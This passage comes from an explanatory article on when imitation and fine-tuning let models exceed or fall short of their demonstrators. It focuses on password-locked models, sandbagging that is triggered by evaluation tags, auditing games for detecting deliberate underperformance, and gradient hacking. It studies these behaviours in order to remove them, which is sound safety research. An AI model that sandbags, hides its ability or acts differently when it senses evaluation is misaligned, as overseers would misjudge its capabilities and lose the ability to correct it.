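Here r_a(x) and r_b(x) are the expected scores of experts a and b on question x, and g(a | x) and g(b | x) are the shares of the training answers to x that come from each. On average, the expert who is better on a question has to answer it more often than the other. This route doesn't depend on a low temperature, because the right answers already dominate the training data.

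The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask which country a person comes from when one expert knows the person's town and another knows which country the town is in. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model for this test, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and taught it the format with 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but combined facts from different experts correctly only 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing rules. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised its score to 37 percent, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60 percent.

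Because the facts were fictional, none of these gains came from prior knowledge. A model that outscores each of its demonstrators may therefore have no hidden competence. A developer who trains a model on answers from a hundred specialists should expect it to outscore any one of them, and needs to compare it with the whole group.

### Stronger models with weaker teachers

In other experiments the extra ability does come from the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large models on the answers of much smaller ones. They worked at OpenAI and intended this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

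PGR = (score after weak training − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. In the running example, the teacher's score is 50 and the student's best is 80, so a PGR of 0.1 would give 53 and 0.5 would give 65.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to 0 with the weakest teachers, passed 0.4 when teacher and student were similar in size, and fell as the student grew. For predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

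Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, this kind of training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. The gains exist because training stops before that point. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a developer in this position doesn't have. The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some of the errors.

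Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is probably because pretraining had already made the correct answer easy for a large model to reach, and because a small model's mistakes followed patterns that were hard to learn from limited data.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the same might not hold when people teach more capable models. First, a future model will probably represent human behavior in detail, mistakes included, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than their student models imitated the errors of small models. Second, their student models were pretrained on a great deal of competent human writing, which may have made good performance unusually easy to bring out. For both reasons, it could be harder for a highly capable model to surpass human demonstrators than it was for the students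 in these experiments to surpass small models.

Later theoretical work also finds that the gain depends on imperfect imitation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for tasks with numerical outputs and under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. For classification tasks, the paper finds that the teacher's quality limits the student, and it warns against training for too long on a weak teacher's answers.

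Developers can get much more out of weak teachers by supplementing imitation. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess puzzles, they did better by training a series of increasingly large models, each on the answers of the one before.

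The highest figure comes from a 2026 project in which AI agents looked for better methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running on Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

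The agents could submit their methods to an evaluation server as they worked, so some of the gain may be specific to that dataset and that pair of models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. Even at face value, 0.97 is what a long search for training methods can achieve with weak answers. The 0.23 is a better guide to what a developer would get from existing methods.

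Agents that learn to act can also surpass their experts if they both imitate and explore. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that rewards an agent for resembling the expert and for visiting unfamiliar situations. According to the paper, the algorithm succeeds partly because seeking novelty also tends to earn reward in the chosen tasks. But in the 30 unsolved problems of the running example, an unusual answer is no more likely to be correct.

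### Training locked models on weaker answers

Unlike the students in these experiments, password-locked models can do much better than they normally do, which makes them closer to the running example. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on answers from Llama-7B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2023. Llama-7B was better than the locked models were without the password, but worse than they were with it. After fine-tuning, the locked models were better than Llama-7B, though often far below what they could do with the password.

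A low temperature doesn't explain the gain, because the paper scored each model on its most likely answer, so a perfect copy of Llama-7B would have tied with Llama-7B. Greenblatt and colleagues think the gain arose because reproducing all of Llama-7B's errors was too hard for the locked model, which is the same mechanism that Burns and colleagues proposed. A small part of the gain could also be an artefact of the locks, since scores on two of the four tasks rose slightly even after training on answers from the weak model that the locked model was already imitating.

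Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude from the shortfall that if the new model could do much more than the old one, a low score after that training would be weaker evidence of its limits than it seemed.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore their full performance. According to the abstract, when the supervisor is much weaker than the model, SFT alone does not bring out full performance, but SFT combined with RL does so reliably. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the tasks were short and single-step, and that narrow fine-tuning may have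 produced a more superficial kind of sandbagging than a model would develop by itself.

These scores are from the end of training. If a few mediocre demonstrations can work better than many, as Greenblatt suggested, a locked model's score should rise well above the demonstrator's level early in SFT and then fall back. Greenblatt and colleagues found only a small overshoot of this kind, and only on mathematics with Llama-7B as the demonstrator. For these models, stopping SFT early would have helped the developer very little.

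Some models also learned to respond to two passwords, one that brought out the strong answers and one that brought out answers at the intermediate level, like those of the later demonstrator. During SFT on the intermediate answers, these models matched the demonstrator's level faster and more closely, and overshot it even less. They probably already had a way of answering at that level, so SFT only had to make it the default.

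This gives some support to Burns and colleagues' worry about human demonstrators. A model that has read millions of pages by people of ordinary ability may already be able to write at that level on request, much like the models with a second password. SFT could then bring it only to the demonstrator's level, because it imitates well, even if it has no plan to hold back. Such a model could match the demonstrator's score with or without copying the demonstrator's errors and reasoning.

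### Ending up below the demonstrator

The ceiling derivation also doesn't establish how close a model will get to its demonstrator. A model that fits the demonstrations imperfectly can do worse, especially on long tasks. If a demonstrator always completes a 100-step task, but the model has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, the model will finish about 37 percent of its attempts. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from these mistakes, because the demonstrator never made them.

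A model can fall short for a different reason when the demonstrator could see something that the model can't. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* calls this the imitation gap. Let s be the full situation that the teacher sees and f(s) the part that the student sees. The paper proves that the student with the lowest loss behaves as follows:

π_student(f(s)) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = f(s)]

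The policy π gives the probability of each action, and S is any situation that could have produced what the student sees. The student's best imitation is an average of what the teacher would do across the situations that look alike to the student. More data and a larger model don't help, because this average already minimizes the loss.

In one of the paper's examples, a reward lies at one end of a corridor. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only a short distance, so the middle of the corridor looks the same to it wherever the reward is. It has seen the teacher go left from there half the time and right the other half, so it learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view.

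If each end is 10 steps away, the teacher needs 10 steps. A student that sees one step ahead would need 19 on average if it picked a direction and turned round when it was wrong. A student that imitates the teacher needs about 91, far more than the teacher and far more than its limited view requires.

Another example has four doors. One is locked and always pays 1 to anyone who enters the right ten-digit code. Of the other three, one pays 2 and two cost 2, and their order changes at random. The teacher knows which door pays 2 and always opens it. An imitator picks among those three doors at random and loses 0.67 on average, though it could earn 1 by learning the code. The teacher never needed the code, so no demonstration contains it. Each digit can take three values, so RL would have to find the right code among 59,049 combinations.

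The paper also describes a dark maze where the student can switch on the lights. The teacher finds its way without light and never touches the switch. The student's training data therefore consists of black images paired with perfect moves, and nothing in it shows that the switch is useful.

The same thing can happen with language models when demonstrators use information that isn't in the prompt, for instance by running a program before they explain what is wrong with it. A model trained on such explanations learns to state a definite cause that it has no way to check.

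This may have affected one of the password-locked tasks, critiquing code. SFT on the reference critiques left the locked models well below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't fit the demonstrations well, and that the strong critiques the password unlocks came from a model trained with RL, which worked better than SFT on the reference critiques. But GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques while inserting the bugs itself, so it knew what it had changed, whereas the locked model saw only the faulty program. When the demonstrations came from the strong model, which had also seen only the faulty program, SFT brought the locked models very close to their performance with the password.

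## Whether the model uses its own competence or copies errors and style

A model that reaches the demonstrator's level after SFT may be doing the task with its own ability, or it may be predicting what the demonstrator would write instead of giving its own best answer. The overall score doesn't show which. Theorists call the second kind of model a human simulator, and Burns and colleagues feared this outcome when people train more capable models.

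### Scoring the demonstrator's failures separately

When a demonstration is correct, a model can predict it well either by solving the problem and writing the solution in the demonstrator's style, or by learning what this demonstrator tends to write. Both approaches can have the same loss, in which case gradient descent doesn't push the model toward either one. They would differ most on demonstrations with wrong answers, but developers usually discard those.

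If the demonstrator's wrong answers stay in the training data, they favour a model that imitates the demonstrator over one that relies on its own ability, which would give those answers a low probability. But a large model could also memorize the wrong answers as exceptions and solve every other problem itself, and its training loss would then be as low as the imitator's. To distinguish this model from the imitator, a developer needs new problems that the demonstrator gets wrong and the model could get right.

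In the running example, 30 of every 100 problems are like this. The developer could take 100 new problems of the same kind, have the demonstrator attempt them all, and score the model separately on the 50 the demonstrator solves and the 50 it fails.

| Solved, of the demonstrator's 50 successes | Solved, of the demonstrator's 50 failures | Total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | The model predicts the demonstrator, or holds back above the demonstrator's level |
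| 31 | 19 | 50 | The model uses its own ability, but unreliably |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | The model is an imperfect copy of the demonstrator |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | The model uses all of its ability |

A model that solved each of its 80 problems in five of every eight attempts would get roughly the scores in the row with 31 and 19. That row has the same total as a perfect mimic's.

When a model scores 50 and 0, its wrong answers also help explain why. If they match the demonstrator's wrong answers much more often than chance would explain, the model is copying. If they don't, it may lack a method for those problems or be holding back. A model that copies errors could still be holding back, because a password-locked model also imitates someone weaker, and a strategic model could choose to do the same.

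The test can mislead if the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose the demonstrator solves every problem half the time, instead of always solving the same half. Sorting the problems by whether it solved them on a single attempt then splits them at random. A perfect mimic solves about half of each group, including the group the demonstrator failed, which looks like independent ability. The developer can avoid this by having the demonstrator try each problem several times. The developer also needs a way to check answers to problems the demonstrator couldn't solve, such as a set of tests for a program.

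*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a real version of this test. The researchers trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. They also trained each large model on correct answers, to estimate what it could do. On questions that the small model got wrong and the large model got right after training on correct answers, the large model was right 71.9 percent of the time when trained on the small model's answers instead. Each question has only two possible answers, so it gave the small model's wrong answer the other 28.1 percent of the time. On questions that the small model got right and the large model got wrong after training on correct answers, training on the small model's answers led the large model to the right answer 42.2 percent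 of the time, so it had also learned things that training on correct answers didn't bring out.

These students mostly used their own competence but copied some errors. The researchers trained them with the confidence term that Burns and colleagues had added to the loss, which works mainly by making students imitate fewer mistakes. Plain SFT would therefore probably have led to more copying. The students returned to their earlier beliefs more often on new questions than on training questions, so a developer who ran the test on the training set would overestimate the copying.

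A student that copies errors may still have the right answer available internally. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct answers was right 72 percent of the time on the original model and 78 percent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on weak answers. A model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers reached 82 percent. Training on flawed answers had therefore made the correct ones easier to read from the activations, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the answers the model gave after that training.

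### Style without ability

Early studies of imitation mostly looked at the opposite case, in which a weak model copies a strong one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

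The imitation models learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. Before training, the base model used a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81 percent, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent.

The imitation models' knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't help. The crowd workers, who weren't experts, often missed mistakes that were stated confidently.

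Imitation worked much better when the demonstrations matched the test. With 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in Natural Questions, the same two models scored 22 and 27. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. They add that demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know may teach it to guess.

These models are old and did not reason at length, but the experiment shows that an answer's appearance can mislead. A developer who judges a warm start by how expert the answers look could mistake the demonstrator's style for competence. The developer could also underestimate a sandbagging model, which may write like its demonstrator despite having far more ability.

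### What reasoning traces teach

Demonstrations for a reasoning model often include a reasoning trace, the steps that lead to the final answer. Traces that end in a wrong answer help distinguish competence from copying, because a model that faithfully copied their results would fail.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained student models on traces from smaller models. In one case the student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through RL. The table shows average scores on five tests, four in mathematics and one in science.

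| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 30.9% |
| Student before training | 30.7% |
| Student after SFT on traces with wrong answers only | 43.8% |
| Student after SFT on all traces | 45.6% |
| Student after SFT on traces with right answers only | 50.8% |

The student and the teacher scored almost the same on their own, yet training the student only on the teacher's failed answers raised its score by 13 points. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the teacher set out a problem well but made a numerical error. The trained student used the same structured approach and got the numbers right. Its answer was 984 tokens long, compared with 307 before training.

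The teacher's way of working mattered more than its score. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than a 32-billion-parameter teacher without the RL training, even though the smaller teacher scored 27.5 percent on one competition and the larger one scored 42.5 percent.

A weak enough teacher made the student worse. When Yuan and colleagues trained a student on all the traces from a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters, the student's score on the MATH test fell from 60.2 to 52.0 percent, towards the teacher's own 32.2 percent. When they used only the correct traces, the student's score rose to 69.2 percent instead.

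In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues damaged reasoning traces in different ways to find out which parts a model learns from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and averaged the fine-tuned model's scores on four mathematics tests. Without this training, the average was 56.7 percent.

| Training traces | Average score |
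|---|---|
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words of reflection such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67 percent of reasoning steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67 percent of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |

A model can't learn arithmetic from traces in which most of the digits are random, so it must have been using arithmetic it already knew. The traces seem to have taught it how to organise its work, including when to check a result and go back. The gap between the models trained on traces with right and wrong final answers may be mostly chance, since about 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from a 30-problem competition on which one model solved 12 and the other 9.

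Copying the style of reasoning didn't help. After training on traces with 67 percent of the steps deleted, the model used reflective words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy fell. The collapse when every digit was random shows that a model can copy damaging content. Random digits throughout are a consistent pattern, which is probably easier to learn than errors scattered among sensible steps.

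Correctness matters more when the model has less ability to draw on. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared human solutions with traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model than the ones trained in the study. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B. There are no human solutions for Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Human solutions | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
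|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Countdown | none | 36% | 16% |

Chandra and colleagues report the best test score during each run, which inflates every figure. Still, training on traces with wrong answers worked as well as training on any other traces for school mathematics, but far worse for Countdown, where the untrained model solved nothing without examples in its prompt.

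A wrong final answer is also a poor sign of how flawed a trace is. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers from the larger Gemma model. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. The researchers also had the larger model write completely flawed reasoning, with invented formulas. Training Gemma-2-2B on these traces lowered its MATH score from 12 percent to 8 percent. The loss at the start of training did not predict this drop. It was 0.59 on the flawed traces, 0.57 on the traces with right answers and 0.86 on the human solutions.

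The high loss on human solutions suggests that their unfamiliar style makes them harder to learn from. To test this, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model paraphrase the solutions without adding anything. The score of Gemma-2-9B, a bigger student, rose from 30 to 37 percent. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model than the originals, so the gain may have come from something else, such as clearer explanations. *TraceForge* (2026), which studies traces rewritten in the style of the student's own model family, also cautions that better scores don't isolate the effect of style.

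A model can copy errors and use its own competence in the same answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes question-answering models trained on incorrect reasoning traces paired with correct final answers. On the main dataset, these models gave more correct final answers than models trained on correct traces, though their intermediate steps were less accurate. The researchers suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning.

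Training on wrong reasoning traces doesn't always help. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), deliberately incorrect traces were among the worst training data for a question-answering task. But correct program-generated traces also did badly, and traces from DeepSeek-R1 worked best for three of the four models. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did best when trained only on correct traces, less well on the full set, and worst on only incorrect traces. Wrong traces seem to help mainly when the student model already has the skills and the trace leads it to use them.

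### Pairing one model's reasoning with another's answers

These methods require someone to write or collect reasoning that the student can imitate. If models reason in neuralese or very idiosyncratic English, that may become impossible, and the developer may be able to demonstrate only the final output. Leaving reasoning out of the loss isn't harmful in itself. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B did better when the loss covered only tool calls and final answers than when it also covered the reasoning.

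A separate experiment examined what happens when the reasoning and the output come from different models. The student was gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, which the experimenters instructed to sandbag on Olympiad mathematics problems and nothing else. Its reasoning is readable, but they treated it as if they couldn't imitate it. They took their demonstrations from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and tried three methods:

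1. **SFT without reasoning.** The experimenters left the student's reasoning section empty and trained it on gpt-4.1-nano's output.
2. **SFT with the student's own reasoning.** The student wrote its reasoning, and the experimenters put gpt-4.1-nano's output after it. The loss covered only the output.
3. **RL on the reasoning.** The student wrote its reasoning and received a higher reward if that reasoning made gpt-4.1-nano's output more probable.

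For a prompt x, reasoning z and demonstrated output y, the reward in the third method is the negative of the SFT loss:

reward(z) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, z, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

To check whether SFT had damaged the student's ability, the experimenters tested the student on Olympiad problems without the instruction to sandbag. Training on programming solutions paired with the student's own reasoning consistently lowered its score. The student often planned one solution while gpt-4.1-nano's program carried out another. In one case, the student planned to build a table of prime factors and use it to compute a least common multiple, but the program instead divided the numbers' greatest common divisor by each number and added the results.

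They tested this explanation in two ways. They removed every example in which the program disagreed with the student's reasoning, and training on the rest caused no meaningful loss of ability. They also correctly predicted that higher reasoning effort would make the damage worse, because the student would spell out its plans in more detail and contradict the programs more clearly. Training on ordinary chat answers written in pirate speech caused no such damage, since the student's reasoning there was short and the answers hardly depended on it.

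A likely mechanism is that the student learned to disregard its own plans. Each example that contradicts the student's reasoning makes it more likely to produce outputs that don't follow from that reasoning, and a model that no longer acts on its reasoning loses much of the benefit of reasoning. If so, a demonstrator could lower the student's score even with correct programs, by solving the problems differently from how the student planned to.

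Filtering helps only if the developer can compare the reasoning with the output. On tasks without a clear answer, the two may never fully agree, and strict filtering leaves little training data. If the model reasoned in neuralese, the developer couldn't make the comparison.

RL on the reasoning recovered nearly full performance when the target outputs came from gpt-oss-20b itself, without the instruction to sandbag, but failed when they came from gpt-4.1-nano. SFT without reasoning avoided the conflict and looked the most promising, although the student then trains without reasoning and works with it afterwards. The student may also stop reasoning altogether, a side effect that *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) investigates in models fine-tuned on answers alone. The SFT methods restored much of the performance the student had been withholding, though mainly by making it worse at following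 instructions in general, including the one to sandbag.

### The starting point for RL

RL samples its attempts from the model that SFT produces. If the demonstrations mainly taught that model how to organise its work, it can fill in the steps with its own knowledge, and some of its attempts at the 30 undemonstrated problems will probably succeed. If it learned the demonstrator's methods instead, all 16 attempts at one of these problems may use versions of a method that doesn't work there, in which case GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero.

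A developer can look for this before the switch to RL by computing the split score from many sampled attempts, since a model whose most likely answer is always the demonstrator's may still solve a problem occasionally. None of these studies tested the models in later RL, and Chandra and colleagues leave the effect of flawed traces on later RL to future work. But a model that has learned the demonstrator's habits starts RL by using them, and RL can't reinforce a better method until the model tries one.

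## What demonstrations do to a model that is holding back

Unlike most of the models in the experiments on reasoning traces, a password-locked model performs below its ability without the password. Experimenters know how well it performs with the password, so they can measure how much of that performance a set of demonstrations restores. They can also check whether the model improves on problems outside the demonstrations. Greenblatt's cascade depends on such improvement, because correcting one deliberate failure is supposed to make others less likely.

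### How many demonstrations it takes

On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of their models' hidden performance with a single good demonstration, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they needed a few hundred. They trained on the same demonstrations many times. They avoided using the strong model's own answers in these tests, because a real developer wouldn't have them.

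They suggest that long answers work better because each one carries more information and is harder to memorise. As a rough calculation, suppose the locked model answers in a weak way by default and a strong way with the password. If each token of a good solution is 5 percent more probable under the strong way, a 300-token solution is 1.05^300 times as probable, or more than two million times. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter. If the strong way gives the right letter 60 percent of the time and the weak way 25 percent, one correct answer is only 2.4 times as probable under the strong way, and it takes about 17 to reach the same ratio. Gradient descent doesn't follow this calculation exactly. The model can also memorise a handful of letters without changing how it answers anything else, which may be why the number of answers actually needed was in the hundreds.

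Putting a correct answer in the prompt didn't have the same effect as training on it. Every MMLU prompt included one example question with its correct answer, but the locked model had still learned to answer badly.

The results changed little when the researchers varied the lock. In one variation, the model solved problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text mathematical notation. A few good Spanish answers restored its performance in Spanish, even though it had seen no correct answers in that format during locking.

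Jang and colleagues built more resistant models that held back when they detected signs of a safety evaluation, and the most firmly locked of these continued to perform poorly under RL. SFT quickly restored the same models' performance. One of them answered biosecurity questions using a search tool and did worse when the prompt contained an evaluation tag. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,560 examples of competent tool use. After 10 training steps, its accuracy on tagged questions had risen from 80 to 98 percent, matching that of an unlocked model after RL. On a separate virology test, it reached the original model's level within 60 steps.

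The other model wrote faulty code when it saw a particular import line. Its demonstrations came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the locked 14-billion-parameter model. A weakly locked version, created with 40 training steps, recovered in about 80 steps. A strongly locked version, created with 180, recovered in about 100, so four and a half times as much locking added only about a quarter to the recovery time. Both versions ended up coding as well with the import line as without it.

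SFT succeeded where RL failed because it supplied the good attempts that the strongly locked models so rarely produced themselves.

### Why filtered answers are a special case

Jang and colleagues kept only Qwen3-4B's high-scoring answers as coding demonstrations, so these were better than its average answer. The coding result therefore does not by itself show that a weaker demonstrator can bring out everything a stronger model is hiding.

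In the running example, the demonstrator solves 50 of 100 problems. If the developer trains on all 100 answers, SFT pushes the model to reproduce the 50 wrong ones too. If the developer keeps only the 50 correct answers, the demonstrator's weakness affects only which problems are covered and how well the answers are written. By contrast, training on Llama-7B's unfiltered answers often left the password-locked models well below their best performance. Even so, weak demonstrations may be enough to stop a model from sandbagging, according to the abstract of *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*.

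Filtering also requires a way to check answers, which a developer may not have for a task such as planning research.

Jang and colleagues call their SFT experiment a "sense check". They note that good demonstrations may not exist for the tasks where exploration hacking would matter most. They leave demonstrations from weaker trusted models or on easier tasks to future work. In the biosecurity experiment, half of the demonstrations carried the evaluation tag, so the model was trained on good behaviour in the same situation where it had been holding back. The researchers describe the fast recovery as encouraging but expected, because narrow fine-tuning had created the habit. The locked model started at 80 percent and had only 18 points to recover.

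### How far the recovery spreads

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether demonstrations help with problems they don't cover. They split the MATH problems by topic and, separately, by difficulty. They split MMLU by subject and named the subject in each prompt, which made the subjects easy to tell apart. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics. In each case they trained the model on 512 good answers from one part and tested it on the others.

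On MATH, demonstrations from a single topic or difficulty level restored performance across all topics and levels as well as demonstrations covering all of them did. Programming demonstrations also restored performance in mathematics, and vice versa. On MMLU, the recovery usually spread to other subjects too, but how far depended on the subject of the demonstrations.

In a harder version, each part had its own password, and the model answered well only if the prompt contained that part's password, not another part's. Training on one part without any password still unlocked the others about as well, even with few demonstrations. But these locks were less reliable to begin with. The models did somewhat better without the password and somewhat worse with it, especially when the parts differed only in difficulty, which is hard to judge from a problem's text.

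The researchers suggest that a model represents correct answers in general more prominently than correct answers in a single subject, such as biology. If so, a demonstration in biology mostly pushes the model towards answering correctly in any subject. Underperformance likewise spread across subjects, including one that the researchers had left out of the locking.

The split by difficulty is the closest of these tests to the running example, because the demonstrator's 50 correct answers resemble demonstrations from the easier part of the test. If the model's habit of holding back works like a password lock, SFT on those 50 answers might restore its ability to solve all 80 problems before RL begins. But GPT-4 wrote the mathematics demonstrations in the experiment, and a weaker demonstrator's correct answers may be less instructive. The model might also be holding back only on the harder problems,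 in which case answers to easier ones may not help.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes a model with a similarly selective habit. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team built five models, two of which underperformed unless they saw a password, and a second team had to work out which ones. Both were built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One, called Cedar, held back on many tests, while the other, Oak, held back only on a set of computer-hacking puzzles.

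The researchers fine-tuned the models on one successful answer from a Claude Opus model, then measured how their scores changed on the same test and on others. The table gives some of the results, including three for models that weren't holding back. One is for Baobab, which the first team built as a decoy, and two are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the second team used for comparison.

| Model | Holds back on | Source of the one answer | Tested on | Change in accuracy |
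|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Many tests | Science questions | Hacking puzzles | +17% |
| Cedar | Many tests | Science questions | Tic-tac-toe | +41% |
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | Hacking puzzles | Hacking puzzles | about +35% |
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | Reasoning tasks | Reasoning tasks | +7% |
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | Reasoning tasks | Hacking puzzles | none |
| Baobab | Nothing | Science questions | Science questions | +10% |
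| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Nothing | Reasoning tasks | Reasoning tasks | +10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Nothing | Programming | Reasoning tasks | +10% |

Cedar's recovery spread widely from every test except tic-tac-toe, while Oak's hardly spread at all. This difference resembles Stastny and Shlegeris's distinction between a global decision to sandbag and a local one, although neither model decided to sandbag, since the experimenters trained the habits in directly.

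Oak is weaker evidence against the cascade than it first appears. It wasn't holding back on the reasoning tasks, so training on them had no deliberate failure to correct. Its 7 percent gain there probably came from repairing a side effect of the locking, because Oak scored 8 percent below the original Llama model on those tasks with or without the password. The cascade begins when training corrects a deliberate failure. Training did this in Cedar and most of the models with several passwords, and the correction spread.

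Oak shows how a warm start can miss the habit. In the running example, the model starts by solving only 20 problems, so at least 30 of the demonstrator's 50 answers are to problems it fails deliberately. If it had instead started by solving all 50 of the demonstrator's problems and deliberately failing only the other 30, it would be in Oak's position. The demonstrations would cover only problems it already solved, and SFT would not change the habit. A warm start may therefore help least when the model already matches the demonstrator and seems not to need one.

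A wide spread under SFT also doesn't show that RL would cause a fast cascade. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that RL on the password-locked models needed a reasonable number of samples, but not few enough to suggest a rapid cascade, and he counts this as some evidence against one.

### Gains in models that aren't holding back

The second team in the auditing game wanted to detect sandbagging as well as remove it, and training was much less reliable for detection than for removal. Before it could train the models, the team spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five correctly. With training and another 80 person-hours, it classified two correctly. The team identified Cedar as a sandbagger because single demonstrations produced large gains, but missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on the hacking puzzles.

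Models that weren't holding back also improved, as the table shows. The team still suspected Baobab of sandbagging because of its gain on science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 percent after one demonstration. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves.

The way the team chose its results may have added to the problem. The team trained each model for many passes over the one answer and kept the version that improved most. On a 100-question test, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent varies by about 5 points by chance, so the best of many versions tends to look better than it is. This would inflate the measured gains of honest models as well as those of sandbaggers.

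The gain from a demonstration can also overstate how much a model was holding back. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. At least 22 points therefore came from something other than undoing the lock, perhaps from help with ordinary difficulties in using tools. Cedar also did better after training on a demonstration than with its password. Likewise, when SFT raises the model in the running example from 20 to 50, the developer can't infer that it was deliberately failing the 30 additional problems it now solves.

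Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on removing possible sandbagging, at least in the short term, and recommend training on the same kind of task as the test. This training also improves honest models, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what a model can do. Some removal methods didn't work, however. The second team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored the performance of some sandbagging models in earlier studies. Refusals nearly disappeared, but performance on most tests got worse.

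### Whether a model could resist SFT

None of these models had a way to resist SFT. Hubinger's confidence in SFT depends on the assumption that models can't gradient hack, which is hard to test directly because nobody has a model that can. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* instead uses indirect evidence from research on tamper resistance, where the goal is to make models whose safety properties survive further fine-tuning.

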